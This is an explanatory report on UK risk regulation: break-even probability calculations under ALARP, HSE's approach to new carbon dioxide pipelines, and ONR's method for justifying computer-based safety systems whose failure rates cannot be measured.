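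The spending limit of about £93,000 seems small for preventing 20 deaths because the estimated frequency of explosions is low. It would be about £930,000 if explosions were ten times as likely, and £9,300 if they were a tenth as likely. For a plant with no relevant accident record, the frequency would be little better than a guess, so the spending limit would be too, even though the other numbers in the calculation are well researched.

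### The value of preventing a fatality

The largest of those numbers is the value of preventing a fatality. As the OECD explains, this is the sum of what many people would pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying. It is not the price of any particular person's life. If 100,000 people would each pay £20 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, together they would pay £2 million to prevent, on average, one death.

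HSE valued preventing a death at about £1 million in 2001, a figure taken from the value the government applied to new road schemes, and at £1.65 million in 2008. The Transport Research Laboratory's *Improving Our Understanding of Cost of Injuries on the Road* notes that the willingness-to-pay method behind the road figures had not changed since 1997. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* gives the current official figure for a fatal injury at work as £2,264,000 in 2025 prices. About three-quarters of this is the human cost, and the rest covers items such as lost output and legal costs. UKOPA's £2.5 million is the 2001 figure raised in line with retail prices. It differs from the current official figure by about a tenth, which is trivial compared with the uncertainty in accident frequencies.

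### The break-even probability

An operator can run HSE's calculation in reverse, starting from the cost of a measure to find how large a cut in the frequency would justify it.

Let C be the cost of the measure, F the proportion factor, V the value of preventing a fatality, N the number of deaths in the accident and T the number of years the measure will last. If the measure cuts the annual probability of the accident by p, its benefit over its lifetime, without discounting, is p × N × V × T. The cost is grossly disproportionate only if it is more than F times that benefit:

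C > F × p × N × V × T

Rearranging gives the value of p at which the cost just stops being grossly disproportionate:

p* = C / (F × V × N × T)

This is the break-even probability, which can be calculated without estimating the risk. At the works with the gas vessel, moving the ten people costs £500,000 and protects them for 20 years. With a factor of 10 and a value of £2 million, the denominator is £4 billion and the break-even probability is 1.25 in 10,000 a year, or 1 in 8,000. With the official value of £2,264,000, it falls to about 1.1 in 10,000, or 1 in 9,100.

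Because the works wants to leave the office where it is, it must argue that moving it would cut the annual chance of ten deaths by less than 1 in 9,100. Its own good record would not help much. As a rule of thumb, a run of years without an accident rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about three divided by the number of years. The works would need some 27,000 accident-free years from comparable vessels, so it would have to use the record of a whole industry and show that its own vessel was no worse than the rest. If it could not, it should move the office.

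The threshold depends heavily on the factor and the number of deaths. The table keeps the cost at £500,000, the period at 20 years and the value at £2,264,000.

| Proportion factor | 10 deaths | 100 deaths | 1,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 910 | 1 in 9,100 | 1 in 91,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,800 | 1 in 18,000 | 1 in 180,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 2,700 | 1 in 27,000 | 1 in 270,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 9,100 | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 910,000 |

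In the office example, the works must pay for the move, whatever the factor, if it cuts the chance by more than 1 in 910 a year. The works can refuse, even with a factor of 10, if it can show that the cut is below 1 in 9,100 a year. Between those values, the answer depends on the factor. No official value has been set for it, and HSE expects it to vary with the risk, which nobody has measured. An operator can avoid this circularity by always using 10. It will then sometimes pay for a measure that a lower factor would not have required, but it will not have to justify a choice of factor without knowing the risk.

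The number of deaths is also an estimate. Ten people work in the office, but for perhaps 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so an explosion at a random time would probably happen when it was empty, as the offices around the Buncefield depot were. Allowing for this, the move is worth its cost only if the explosion it protects against has a frequency of at least about 1 in 2,100 a year. A calculation that counts only deaths sets the threshold too high, because preventing injuries is also a benefit. In HSE's chemical-plant example, injuries made up more than a quarter of the total benefit. Discounting at the 1.5% a year that HSE allows for safety benefits makes less difference, moving the threshold from 1 in 9,100 to about 1 in 7,800 before allowing for the hours when the office is empty.

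The calculation also treats one accident that kills ten people as equal to ten accidents that kill one each. HSE believes that society is more averse to the single large accident, and thinks judgements of gross disproportion should reflect this. In its COMAH guidance, HSE nevertheless preferred a simple count of expected deaths, because research had questioned mathematical weightings for scale. An operator can allow for the aversion by using a higher disproportion factor. HSE suggested that assessors might also raise the factor where there were hospitals or many children nearby.

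The break-even probability also doesn't show whether a measure works. It is the cut in risk that would justify the cost, so a measure that prevents only half the accidents needs a starting risk twice as high as one that prevents them all. This matters most when the potential death toll is very large. For an accident that could kill a million people, a £500,000 measure lasting 20 years breaks even at about 1 in 900 million a year. No record could show that the risk is lower than that, so the calculation favours every measure that has any effect, including some that would achieve almost nothing. The operator is left to argue about how effective each measure is, and the formula doesn't help decide which to take first.

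HSE's rules on cost-benefit analysis still apply when the calculation is run backwards. An operator cannot use it to reject good practice, to justify an intolerable risk, or as its only argument that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable.

### Arguments in words

Most operators will never write a formula, and regulators don't expect them to. HSE thought many decisions needed only professional judgement about the cost of a measure and the casualties it would prevent, perhaps with a crude calculation. ONR wants objective, properly reasoned arguments supported by evidence.

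Arguments against a further measure are most persuasive when they hold whatever the probability of an accident. Flame-resistant clothing would do little to protect office staff in an explosion, however likely an explosion is. Moving the office would protect nobody from the vessel once the works has switched to electric heating and removed it.

A verbal argument about cost can also be sound if the cost is very high or very low. If rebuilding the works on another site would cost £50 million, with the same ten people at risk over the same 20 years, the break-even probability is about 1 in 91 a year. To show that such vessels explode less often than that, the works would need only about 270 accident-free years from comparable ones, which 27 sites could supply in a decade. With that record, it could fairly call the cost of moving "obviously disproportionate". A £5,000 gas detector that prevented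 the explosion would break even at about 1 in 910,000 a year, and no plausible record could show that the risk is already lower. The works should buy the detector, and can decide this without a calculation.

In the middle cases, a verbal argument tends to rest on an unstated guess about the risk. Suppose the works writes that an explosion is very unlikely, that moving the office would involve considerable expense, and that the cost is therefore grossly disproportionate. That conclusion depends on how unlikely an explosion is. With a disproportion factor of 10, it implies that the move would cut the chance of ten deaths by less than 1 in 9,100 a year, and the works has given no evidence for this. Two engineers could both sign the statement while one had 1 in 1,000 in mind and the other 1 in 100,000, and on the first figure the works would be breaking the law.

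A reviewer can test a claim that a further measure is not reasonably practicable by asking how likely the accident would have to be for the conclusion to change. If the writer can answer, and can explain why the actual likelihood must be lower, the argument is sound even without a calculation. If the writer has never considered the question, the conclusion probably came from the cost alone.

According to slides from a May 2006 meeting of UKOPA (2006), pipeline operators need not make the demonstration quantitative, but novel situations usually need quantification. Novel situations also have the least data on frequency. Even for a new type of plant, an operator can usually estimate what a measure would cost, how long it would last and how many people it would protect. Calculating the break-even probability requires only those estimates and the two official conventions. The operator must then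 judge the likelihood and defend that judgement openly.

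## Making the case for a first-of-a-kind technology

A first-of-a-kind technology has no established practice covering all of it, and no accident record to show that a further measure is not worth its cost. Its developer has the same legal duty as the developer of a familiar technology. In the offshore industry's framework, decisions about its risks belong in context C, which calls for a precautionary approach. According to HSE's *Expert guidance on risk management*, HSE's ALARP guidance for inspectors is for unusual activities that do not yet have good practice, and for sites where there is a risk of disaster.

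Some established good practice nearly always applies to a new kind of plant, because the plant still contains ordinary pumps, welds and alarms. HSE's *Policy and guidance on reducing risks as low as reasonably practicable* (2003), which deals with design, tells inspectors to judge such a plant by whatever agreed good practice exists and by general principles, such as trying to eliminate a hazard before controlling it. HSE adds that joining separate systems can increase the risk, so a developer must assess the complex plant as a whole even if every component meets its own standards.

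### Choosing the concept

Designers can reduce risk most before they settle on a concept. Rerouting a pipeline around a village is much cheaper on a map than after the pipe is in the ground. HSE wants the choice of concept to take account of the plant's whole life, from construction and commissioning through operation, maintenance and foreseeable modifications to decommissioning. It accepts that a developer may take more risk at one stage to avoid a larger risk at another. For example, a vessel that is awkward to install may be much safer to clean for the next 30 years.

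Like ONR, HSE wants the developer to start with the safest practicable option, and to move to the next safest only if the cost would be grossly disproportionate. HSE imposes no explicit general duty to record the rejected options, but it doubts that anyone could show that a risk is ALARP without referring to them.

A new plant is usually compared with a design already known to be reasonably practicable, but a new technology may have no such design. The nearest substitute is an older technology that does the same job. HSE expects a new facility to pose no more risk than the best existing practice for comparable functions.

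Whether a design passes can depend on the baseline. Suppose that design B costs £2 million more than baseline design A and prevents harm worth £1 million, while design C costs £9 million more than A and prevents harm worth £1.2 million. With a proportion factor of 10, C passes against A, because it costs 7.5 times its benefit, but fails against B, because the extra £7 million prevents only £200,000 more harm, a ratio of 35.

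HSE told its major-hazards inspectors to compare every option with the same baseline, which would require C. But Oil & Gas UK accepts that a costly measure may no longer be reasonably practicable once a cheaper one is in place, which would allow B. HSE's design guidance also gives some support for B, since it treats a sudden jump in cost or risk between neighbouring options as a strong sign of where to stop. A developer who prefers B should still expect an inspector to ask about C.

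### Uncertainty and precaution

HSE's 2001 policy distinguishes uncertainty, where people know what could cause harm but cannot say precisely how likely or how bad it would be, from ignorance, where they are unaware of something that matters. More data and better models can reduce uncertainty. HSE's remedy for ignorance is to involve people from many disciplines and publish the reasoning early, so that outsiders can point out what the developer has missed.

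When a hazard is too uncertain for an ordinary risk assessment, HSE constructs credible scenarios of how it could cause harm. These range from the most likely worst case to the worst case possible, and HSE moves towards the latter as uncertainty grows. For example, it might assume that a chemical suspected of causing cancer does cause it, and control the chemical accordingly.

When the likelihood of an accident is hard to judge, HSE gives more weight to the consequences, and in the extreme case assumes that the accident will happen. When the consequences are hard to judge, it assigns assumed consequences to the hazard. It does not take a lack of evidence of risk as evidence that there is no risk, though it accepts that a thorough search that keeps finding nothing may be some evidence of this.

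A developer who took the extreme assumption literally could almost never reject a measure because of its cost, since almost any expense is proportionate to preventing a disaster that is certain to happen. HSE does not explain how to take cost into account under this assumption. The assumption is most useful for deciding which accidents the design must withstand. To decide how much to spend, the developer still has to make an argument about likelihood, if only through the break-even probability.

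HSE also rejects the idea that an activity may go ahead simply because measures exist to control its risks, particularly if nobody can estimate those risks well. Its example is the type of reactor used at Chernobyl, which it would not license in Britain. Under certain conditions, losing liquid cooling water speeds up the nuclear reaction in that design, which produces more heat and boils off more water. HSE wants designers to remove such a fault rather than add protective systems to contain it.

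### Substitutes for established practice

A developer can borrow practice from a related industry, whose controls reflect decades of experience with accidents. HSE also assesses novel hazards by comparing them with similar existing ones and applying a similarly strict regime. However, two hazards may be alike in one respect and differ in another, and the developer chooses the comparison. It should therefore list the differences and check whether any of them makes a borrowed control ineffective.

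Tests at full or nearly full scale provide direct evidence of what an accident would do, which small experiments and computer models may get wrong. They are expensive, so there are usually only a few, and they don't cover conditions that nobody thought to test. They are also much more informative about consequences than about frequency. For example, burst tests show how far a pipe will tear but not how often pipes burst.

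Larger safety margins compensate for imprecise knowledge, as when a designer doubles a separation distance because two models disagree. Designers can add a margin without estimating probabilities, but it helps only if they know which direction is safe. A margin against one kind of failure may not protect against another. Thicker steel is stronger, but a release that chills it enough can still make it brittle.

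Staged introduction limits the harm while the operator learns. The operator starts with a small quantity, a low pressure or a remote site, and sets hold points, at which work stops until someone has reviewed specified evidence. This reveals common faults while their consequences are small. It gives little assurance about rare disasters, because a few good years at small scale are weak evidence about an accident expected once in 10,000 years, and some hazards appear only at full size. Hold points also become harder to keep to once a company has spent most of its money. They work better if the company has written down in advance what result would stop the project.

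The developer can also talk to the regulator early. HSE suggests that its inspectors consider intervening during the first discussions of a project, when the developer ranks its concepts, during detailed design, and again during construction. An objection at the concept stage costs far less to resolve than one after commissioning. But HSE sometimes has no formal power to halt a design, and can only warn the developer that it may face enforcement once the plant is running. HSE also tells inspectors to explain which aspects they have reviewed, because a developer may otherwise assume that the regulator has approved everything.

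### Carbon dioxide at high pressure

Carbon capture and storage relies on all of these substitutes. Operators remove carbon dioxide from the exhaust of power stations and factories, pipe it away and inject it deep underground. To move large quantities economically, they compress it into a "dense phase". This is either a liquid or, above about 31°C and 74 times atmospheric pressure, a supercritical fluid, which is as dense as a liquid but flows like a gas.

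Industry has used carbon dioxide for more than a century in products such as fizzy drinks and fire extinguishers, but in much smaller amounts. Harper calculated for HSE in 2011, in *Assessment of the major hazard potential of carbon dioxide (CO2)*, that a power station burning 8,000 tonnes of coal a day would produce up to 30,000 tonnes of the gas. A single pipeline could hold 10,000 tonnes.

Carbon dioxide does not burn, but it is toxic as well as displacing oxygen, which people tend to overlook. Harper reported that breathing air containing 7.9% carbon dioxide for ten minutes would kill between 1% and 5% of people, and that at 10.5% half would die. The margin between a survivable and a deadly exposure is therefore narrow. The gas is also heavier than air, so it can collect in hollows. An engineer quoted in The Chemical Engineer's *Making a Safe Space for Carbon* said that part of a leaking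 cloud is invisible, because the white mist that marks a leak is mostly water vapour.

Previous accidents were either too small or too large to establish how dangerous a large carbon dioxide pipeline would be. In 2008 a fire-extinguishing system in Mönchengladbach, Germany, released about 15 tonnes of the gas, which poisoned 107 people but killed none. In 1986 Lake Nyos in Cameroon released an estimated 1.6 million tonnes of volcanic carbon dioxide, which killed about 1,700. Carbon capture projects would mostly hold amounts between these two.

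### What the experiments found

Gant and Chaplin (2023), two HSE scientists, recalled in *Carbon Capture Utilisation and Storage (CCUS)* that researchers listed the main safety questions at a 2007 conference in Edinburgh. Nobody could confidently predict how far a jet of gas, liquid and solid carbon dioxide would spread. Escaping carbon dioxide becomes extremely cold, so it might embrittle steel or form dry ice that blocks valves. Researchers also suspected that a crack could run far along a pipe.

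Harper estimated that the sudden failure of a large storage vessel could endanger people between 50 and 400 metres away, but the result depended on the choice of models. For a release of 1,000 tonnes, one combination of models gave distances 1.3 to 3.9 times as long as another. He believed that nobody had validated any of the available models for this purpose. One developer had used experimental data to improve its model, but the data were confidential, so HSE could not check the result. The calculated distances were also slightly shorter in a light wind than in a stronger one, so a designer who assumed a light wind as the worst case, as engineers often do for a heavy gas, would have been slightly less cautious than intended.

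Harper nevertheless concluded that carbon dioxide could cause a major accident, in line with other substances for which HSE already required safety reports. The models gave different distances, but even the lowest estimates put people nearby in danger, so this conclusion did not require a frequency estimate.

Finding out how far a crack would spread required tests on real pipes. When a natural gas pipe bursts, the pressure inside usually falls faster than the crack travels, so the crack stops. Dense carbon dioxide starts turning into gas as it escapes, which holds up the pressure at the tip of the crack, so the crack may keep going. Impurities such as nitrogen and hydrogen change the pressure at which the carbon dioxide turns into gas. In its COOLTRANS programme, National Grid burst full-size pipes containing dense carbon dioxide and found that the standard calculation for natural gas could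 underestimate how tough the steel must be. DNV, an engineering and certification company, then ran two more full-scale burst tests in Britain with an Australian research centre. Maritime Magazines' *Carbon Capture, Utilization & Storage* describes these tests as work towards new industry guidance.

HSE's Buxton laboratory released carbon dioxide at laboratory and field scale and evaluated models of how it spreads (HSE). By the time HSE revised its pipeline guidance in the 2010s, it could tell designers to use models validated by experiments with carbon dioxide, at least for how the gas leaves the pipe.

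In 2023 there were still large gaps in knowledge of how carbon dioxide escapes and spreads when a pipeline ruptures. Gant and Chaplin noted that estimates of the release from the crater formed when a buried pipe ruptures depended on only two experiments. Fast computer models could not represent a cloud flowing downhill. Downhill flow had already mattered at Satartia, Mississippi, where a pipeline rupture in February 2020 sent 45 people to hospital. Gant and Chaplin cited the incident for its lessons about emergency response, and wondered whether rescuers might use electric vehicles, since ordinary engines can stall in the gas.

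Gant and Chaplin also described Skylark, a programme costing about $12 million to study releases from craters, over slopes and through vents. It was due to start in summer 2024 and last three years. One of the first British projects, the East Coast Cluster, was due to operate by 2027, so its designers would have had to settle much of the design before the results came in. Gant and Chaplin asked whether cautious approaches were necessary in the short term but did not answer. Under the reasoning in HSE's 2001 policy they are, because the missing experiments concern consequences that could be severe.

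The second of the early projects, HyNet in north-west England and north Wales, planned to begin by piping carbon dioxide as a gas and to move to dense phase offshore later. Starting with gas would reduce the hazard because the pipes would hold less, but researchers had done less work on gaseous pipes than on dense-phase ones, and Gant and Chaplin were less certain about how to stop cracks in a gas-phase line.

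### The borrowed pipeline standards

HSE's *Pipeline design codes and standards for use in UK CO2 Storage* (2008) identified four European or British documents that designers could use. All four applied to carbon dioxide, but three classed it as a non-flammable, non-toxic gas, and none covered the dense phase. HSE did not consider this an oversight, because nobody had asked the standards bodies to cover an activity that had not yet happened. It recommended that designers using the European standard, BS EN 14161, also follow the practice in the British document PD 8010.

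Oil companies in the United States had piped carbon dioxide for years and injected it into oilfields to force out more oil, but the federal code covered only the supercritical phase. One of the two associated engineering standards excluded carbon dioxide, and the other did not list it among the fluids the standard was intended for. HSE concluded that British designers would gain little by adopting them. There was also much less reliability data than for oil and gas pipelines, so the American experience did not supply good failure rates.

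HSE therefore filled the gap mainly by analogy with natural gas. Earlier work had suggested that carbon dioxide should be classed as dangerous because of the area it could affect. HSE's *Comparison of risks from carbon dioxide and natural gas pipelines* also examined the risk. From this research HSE concluded that a large release of carbon dioxide posed a similar level of risk to one of natural gas. In its *Guidance on conveying carbon dioxide in pipelines*, HSE told designers to consider putting carbon dioxide in a hazard category similar to that of high-pressure natural gas, rather than the milder one in the codes.

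The analogy with natural gas was a sound guide to how seriously to take the hazard, but a much weaker guide to design, because carbon dioxide can form dry ice, turns into acid when wet and keeps a crack supplied with pressure in a way that natural gas does not. HSE therefore listed the differences, from corrosion to valve seals. It also told operators to use sound engineering and empirical evidence to support any probability model that was not fully validated, until detailed standards appeared. By then, DNV and the Energy Institute, a professional body, had published supplementary guidance specific to carbon dioxide.

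### HSE's regulation before and after April 2026

During this research, sections 2 and 3 of the 1974 Act and the general design rules in the Pipelines Safety Regulations 1996 applied to carbon dioxide pipelines on land. But the regulations did not class carbon dioxide as a "dangerous fluid", so operators did not have the extra duties that apply to major accident hazard pipelines, and there were no planning controls on building beside the pipelines. Offshore, HSE's jurisdiction covered storage and injection only when the carbon dioxide was a gas, not in its dense phase.

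HSE (2026) acknowledged that rules written for oil and gas limited its ability to ensure appropriate standards as projects developed. It consulted on a remedy between June and August 2025 and received 77 responses, mostly supportive. Several called for requirements proportionate to the risk. Nine objected to a proposed fixed rule on emergency shutdown valves for all pipes at least 40 millimetres wide that rise to an offshore installation. They wanted each operator to decide based on its own risks.

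HSE went ahead with the proposals. Its board cleared them in November 2025 under the title "Safety Regulations", but the final instrument is UK Parliament's *Carbon Capture Utilisation and Storage and Offshore Hydrogen Production (Miscellaneous Amendments) Regulations* (2026), numbered SI 2026/185. Ministers made it on 10 March 2026, and it came into force on 6 April. As its title suggests, it amends existing regulations and does not create a separate regime.

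HSE's *Regulating carbon capture utilisation and storage and offshore hydrogen production* explains that a pipeline carrying carbon dioxide for capture and storage now counts as a major accident hazard pipeline whether its contents are gaseous, liquid or supercritical. Its operator must notify HSE before building it, write a major accident prevention document and prepare for emergencies. Offshore installations that store carbon dioxide or produce hydrogen need safety cases. HSE's *Public consultation response* announced the regulations together with a companion order that extends the 1974 Act to these offshore activities.

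The law now requires a safety case for an activity whose good engineering practice is still incomplete, and the regulations do not supply the missing practice. HSE's *Major hazard potential of carbon capture utilisation and storage*, updated on 2 April 2026, warns that existing standards such as those for natural gas "may not always be sufficient". Operators must justify their designs by engineering argument and keep working on how releases spread, what separation distances to use and how to build the plant.

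It also leaves onshore capture under lighter rules than the rest of the chain. Carbon dioxide is still not a dangerous substance under COMAH, so an onshore capture site needs a COMAH safety report only if it holds enough of another substance that is. This is defensible for most capture sites, which Harper expected to hold less than 50 tonnes of carbon dioxide. But he did not rule out larger stores on land, and his longest danger distances were for large, cold storage vessels. The operator of such a store would still owe the general duty, but would not have to submit its argument to the regulator first.

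### Can a new technology escape the duty?

The duty to reduce risk applies before an industry has agreed on safety measures, even if nobody has worked out how to make the technology safe. Some measures are nearly always available, such as using a smaller quantity, choosing a more remote site or starting more slowly. A developer that took none of them would have to prove under section 40 that none was reasonably practicable, and pointing out that nobody had tried them would not be enough. If the remaining risk were intolerable, HSE would expect the activity to stop.

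The argument is stronger against specific rules. HSE judged in 2011 that carbon dioxide could cause major accidents, but the law did not treat its pipelines accordingly until 2026. The general duty covered part of the gap, but an inspector enforcing it had to argue each point from first principles, with no notification or prevention document to start from. The delay probably harmed nobody, because no carbon dioxide pipelines for capture and storage were operating in Britain. A regulator would not have 15 years to get specific rules in place for a technology that reached the public within months of its invention.

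### Does the duty stop innovation?

The opposite complaint is that a duty to reduce unknown risks makes new technology too expensive to try. The British experience with carbon capture only weakly supports this. Projects were slow, but the clearest setback was financial, when the government cancelled a £1 billion competition to fund them in November 2015. The present government has since committed £21.7 billion to two clusters of projects. Most companies that responded to HSE's consultation wanted the regulations, and some thought they would help public confidence. Goal-setting law also left designers free to use borrowed standards and new evidence.

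The duty adds costs, and nobody knew them well in this case. HSE extrapolated from oil and gas pipelines and estimated that the prevention document would cost about £28,000. The four respondents who gave their own figures suggested between £40,000 and £200,000. HSE raised its estimate by 25%, to £35,000, which is still below the lowest respondent's figure. These amounts are trivial for a project of this size, but a new technology makes the cost side of the comparison uncertain as well as the risk. HSE (2025) told its board that most of the cost would come from reducing risk, not from paperwork.

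The complaint is stronger where the new technology would replace something more dangerous. An old plant can keep running if modernising it would cost too much, so an expensive requirement for the new one can prolong the danger. The new developer's calculation omits the people the old plant endangers and the benefit of storing carbon dioxide instead of releasing it. The Fingleton taskforce's proposal to consider whether a measure would prevent a desirable activity was partly an answer to this problem.

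A developer who thinks the comparison is unfair can make a useful argument within existing law by showing that its design poses less risk than the plant it would replace. HSE would still ask what more the developer could do at reasonable cost. If nobody yet knows whether a measure would help, a test or a smaller first stage will usually be better than abandoning the project or building it at full size.

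## Software and AI components whose failure rate cannot be measured

Engineers cannot test a reactor's shutdown computer the way the carbon dioxide researchers could test a pipe, by bursting it and measuring what happened. The computer must fail so rarely that an affordable test programme may never show a failure. Nuclear operators use such computers anyway, and ONR has a settled method for judging their safety cases. That method is the closest working precedent for showing that a risk is ALARP when nobody can credibly measure the probability of failure.

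### Why software fails systematically

Valves fail because they corrode or wear. Two identical valves wear at different rates and seldom stick at the same time, so fitting a second one makes the plant more reliable. Engineers can also measure how often such valves fail and use that rate in calculations.

Software fails because of mistakes in its specification or code, not because it wears out. The program fails every time its inputs lead it through the faulty part. Engineers call this a systematic failure. A second copy of the same program adds little protection, because it may receive the same inputs and fail in the same way. On the first Ariane 5 flight, in June 1996, a number grew too large for the space the programmers had given it, and the backup and main navigation computers, which ran identical software, failed within a fraction of a second of each other. The same code had flown successfully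 on Ariane 4, whose flight path never produced such a large number.

It still makes sense to speak of the probability that software will fail, even though its faults are fixed, because nobody knows when the plant will produce the inputs that trigger them. For a protection system, the relevant figure is the probability of failure on demand, which is the probability that the system fails to act when needed. This depends on the conditions of use as well as the program, so a good record in one plant may be weak evidence of reliability in another.

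### What failure-free testing can support

Suppose an operator wants to show by testing that a protection system fails no more than once in 10,000 demands. If the true probability of failure is p, the chance that the system passes n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. The operator needs enough tests that a system as bad as 1 in 10,000 would have at most a 5% chance of passing them all:

(1 − 0.0001)^n ≤ 0.05

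n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,956

About 30,000 tests without a failure therefore support the claim at 95% confidence, in line with the rule of thumb for accident-free years. ONR's 2023 guide for inspectors, *Computer Based Safety Systems*, suggests 99% confidence, which takes about 46,000 tests. The next table shows how many tests are needed as the claim becomes stricter. The last column assumes one rig running one test an hour.

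| Claimed probability of failure on demand | Tests for 95% confidence | Tests for 99% confidence | Time for the 95% tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 460 | 12 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 | 4 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 | 3.4 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 460,000 | 34 years |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 46 million | 3,400 years |

After a single failure, the supplier has to correct the fault and start the count again, because the corrected program is a different program. Even software ten times better than the claim, failing once in 100,000 demands, has about a 26% chance of failing at least once in the 30,000 tests.

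The arithmetic also holds only under conditions that ONR lists. The tests must be a random sample of the demands the plant will make, in the proportions in which they will occur. The system must start every test in the same state and in the configuration it will have in use. Someone must also know the right answer to each test, which can be hard to arrange for tens of thousands of tests. ONR restricts the technique to systems that act on demand and excludes those that control a process continuously.

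Butler and Finelli, of NASA, showed in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that testing cannot feasibly demonstrate the failure rates required of the most critical aircraft software. The usual target for a failure that would destroy an airliner is one in a billion per hour. Demonstrating that rate at 95% confidence would take some 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340 years with a thousand computers running day and night. They also rejected the usual alternative, which is to have several teams write different versions of the software and multiply the small failure probabilities together. The multiplication assumes that the versions fail independently, and testing cannot confirm this at such low rates either. An earlier experiment by Knight and Leveson had found that separately written programs failed on the same inputs far more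 often than independence would predict.

Littlewood and Strigini showed in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that, for an assessor with no strong opinion beforehand, a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has roughly an even chance of running for another 1,000. For an even chance of a billion hours, it must already have run for a billion without failure. They concluded that other kinds of evidence, including the quality of the development process, could add only modestly to what testing supports. An assessor can be much more confident only if they were already very confident before the test began.

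These results imply that a determined operator can support a claim of around 1 in 10,000, but not one thousands of times stronger. Regulators have designed their methods to account for this gap.

### How IEC 61508 ties methods to integrity levels

IEC 61508, the main international standard for safety systems that depend on electronics and software, defines four safety integrity levels. For a system that acts on demand, level 1 means a failure probability between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100. Each higher level is ten times stricter, so level 4 means a probability between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000.

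Engineers can check the figure against failure data for hardware, but for software the standard substitutes a list of development methods and grades each one by level. In the 2010 edition, tests that exercise every branch in the code are "recommended" at levels 1 and 2 and "highly recommended" at levels 3 and 4. A developer who omits a highly recommended method must justify leaving it out.

The level comes from a calculation. Suppose a fault that needs the protection system occurs once in ten years, and the operator wants the resulting accident no more than once in 100,000 years. The system may then fail on at most 1 in 10,000 demands. This figure determines how much care the software needs, but it doesn't show that the care has produced the required reliability. The operator claims a reliability for the finished software because it was written by methods that experts consider suitable, and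 nobody has measured how often software written by those methods fails.

Operators can also compare older systems with the standard. According to The 61508 Association's industry guide *Legacy Systems* (2009), operators do not have to replace a control system merely because it predates IEC 61508, but they should review it for systematic failures, including software design errors, and justify it against modern standards if the consequences of failure are severe.

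### ONR's method, step by step

In its guide, ONR says operators should first justify using a computer, since complexity makes safety harder to demonstrate, and should keep the design as simple as possible. Without special evidence, they may claim only that the software fails on about 3 in 10 demands. To claim a lower failure rate, they must follow the full procedure.

The operator then classifies the system by the importance of what it does. ONR links each class to a set of IEC 61508 methods and to a limit on the reliability the operator can claim.

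| Class of system | Methods ONR expects at first | Claim ONR accepts at first | Best claim with stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (least important) | Level 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | Level 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 (most important) | Level 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

In every class, ONR at first credits the operator with only the weakest figure in the band that IEC 61508 assigns to the methods used. To claim a better figure, the operator needs further evidence, such as the use of some methods from the level above.

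The next step is to show what ONR calls "production excellence". The supplier should have followed current standards for software design, used a modern quality management system and tested every function. People who did not specify or design the system should check each stage of production and test the complete system against its specification. Tests should run every line of code at least once and, for class 1 systems, also cover the branches and paths through the code. Once installed, the whole system should run on site for an extended period before the plant becomes radioactive, for example 12 months for the most important reactor systems.

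If this review finds weaknesses in how the software was produced, the operator must compensate with work aimed at those weaknesses. A supplier that kept poor records of its code reviews, for example, might have to repeat them. ONR does not let the operator also count this compensating work as independent evidence.

The next step is independent checking, in which a team with no connection to the supplier examines the finished software, preferably with different techniques. The team analyses the code without running it, using a different tool from the supplier's, and reviews the design process and the test programme. This step also includes statistical tests of the kind worked through above, if the supplier has not already run them. Independent checking is hard for a commercial device whose maker will not release its code. ONR expects the operator to make reasonable efforts to get the code,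 and otherwise to show that there is no reasonably practicable alternative.

If the independent checkers find many faults, the supplier's process may have let others through too. As well as having those faults corrected, the operator has to review production, look for similar errors elsewhere and then repeat enough of the independent checks.

ONR considers 1 in 10,000 the lowest failure probability that can be justified for a single computer-based safety system, however good the evidence. It cites international guidance and a British study group's 1998 report, *The use of computers in safety-critical applications*, in support. It could accept a lower figure if software engineering advances. The total risk reduction claimed for several minor systems is limited to about a factor of ten, so small claims cannot be combined to get round the limit.

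A reactor may need much more protection than the cap allows. Sizewell B needed its protection to fail no more than once in 10 million demands. The designers split this between a primary system, at 1 in 1,000, and a secondary system, at 1 in 10,000. They justified multiplying the two figures on the grounds that the secondary system was simple hardware. ONR still considers it an open question whether two complex computer systems can be independent enough for this, and it normally expects one of the two systems to be simple hardware. It may accept two different computer systems as a special case, after an independent assessment of everything that could make both fail together.

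Finally, the operator has to explain why it is confident in the system and why further measures, such as another analysis tool, more tests, a simpler design or a hardware backup, are not reasonably practicable. This step makes the method an ALARP demonstration. The operator has to justify leaving out these measures just as it would a blast wall or a second valve.

ONR tells inspectors to rely mainly on engineering evidence and treat numbers as support. The judgement about software faults is qualitative, based on the complexity of the design, the quality of production, test results and experience in use. The resulting claim is still expressed as a number and used in the plant's overall risk calculation, where someone who has not read the software case may mistake it for a measurement.

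### Does a good process prove a good product?

McDermid (2001), in *Software Safety: Where's the Evidence?*, objected that nobody had established a link between the methods that standards prescribe at each level and the failure rate of the resulting software. If that is right, "level 4" describes how much effort a supplier made but is little guide to how often its program will fail. Even good engineers who follow every recommended method can build unsafe software if the specification omits a hazard, because they can implement and verify that specification correctly without ever addressing the hazard.

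This objection applies only partly to ONR's procedure, which never relies on process evidence alone. The independent team examines the finished program, and the results of statistical testing do not depend on how the program was written. For claims down to 1 in 10,000, an operator that can run the tests has direct evidence about the product. Process evidence is also much better at revealing bad software than at proving that software is good. For example, if a supplier cannot say which version it tested, an assessor has reason to doubt the software even without a failure rate.

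These replies are weaker where the operator has not run the tests, which ONR highly recommends but does not always require. The claim then depends on a convention about what good methods achieve, and is capped low largely to limit the damage if that convention is wrong. Specialists have not settled how much weight each kind of evidence deserves. In *Nuclear regulations in transition*, Bishop (2025) reported that his firm, Adelard, was leading research for the nuclear industry on how to balance a supplier's production evidence against independent assessment.

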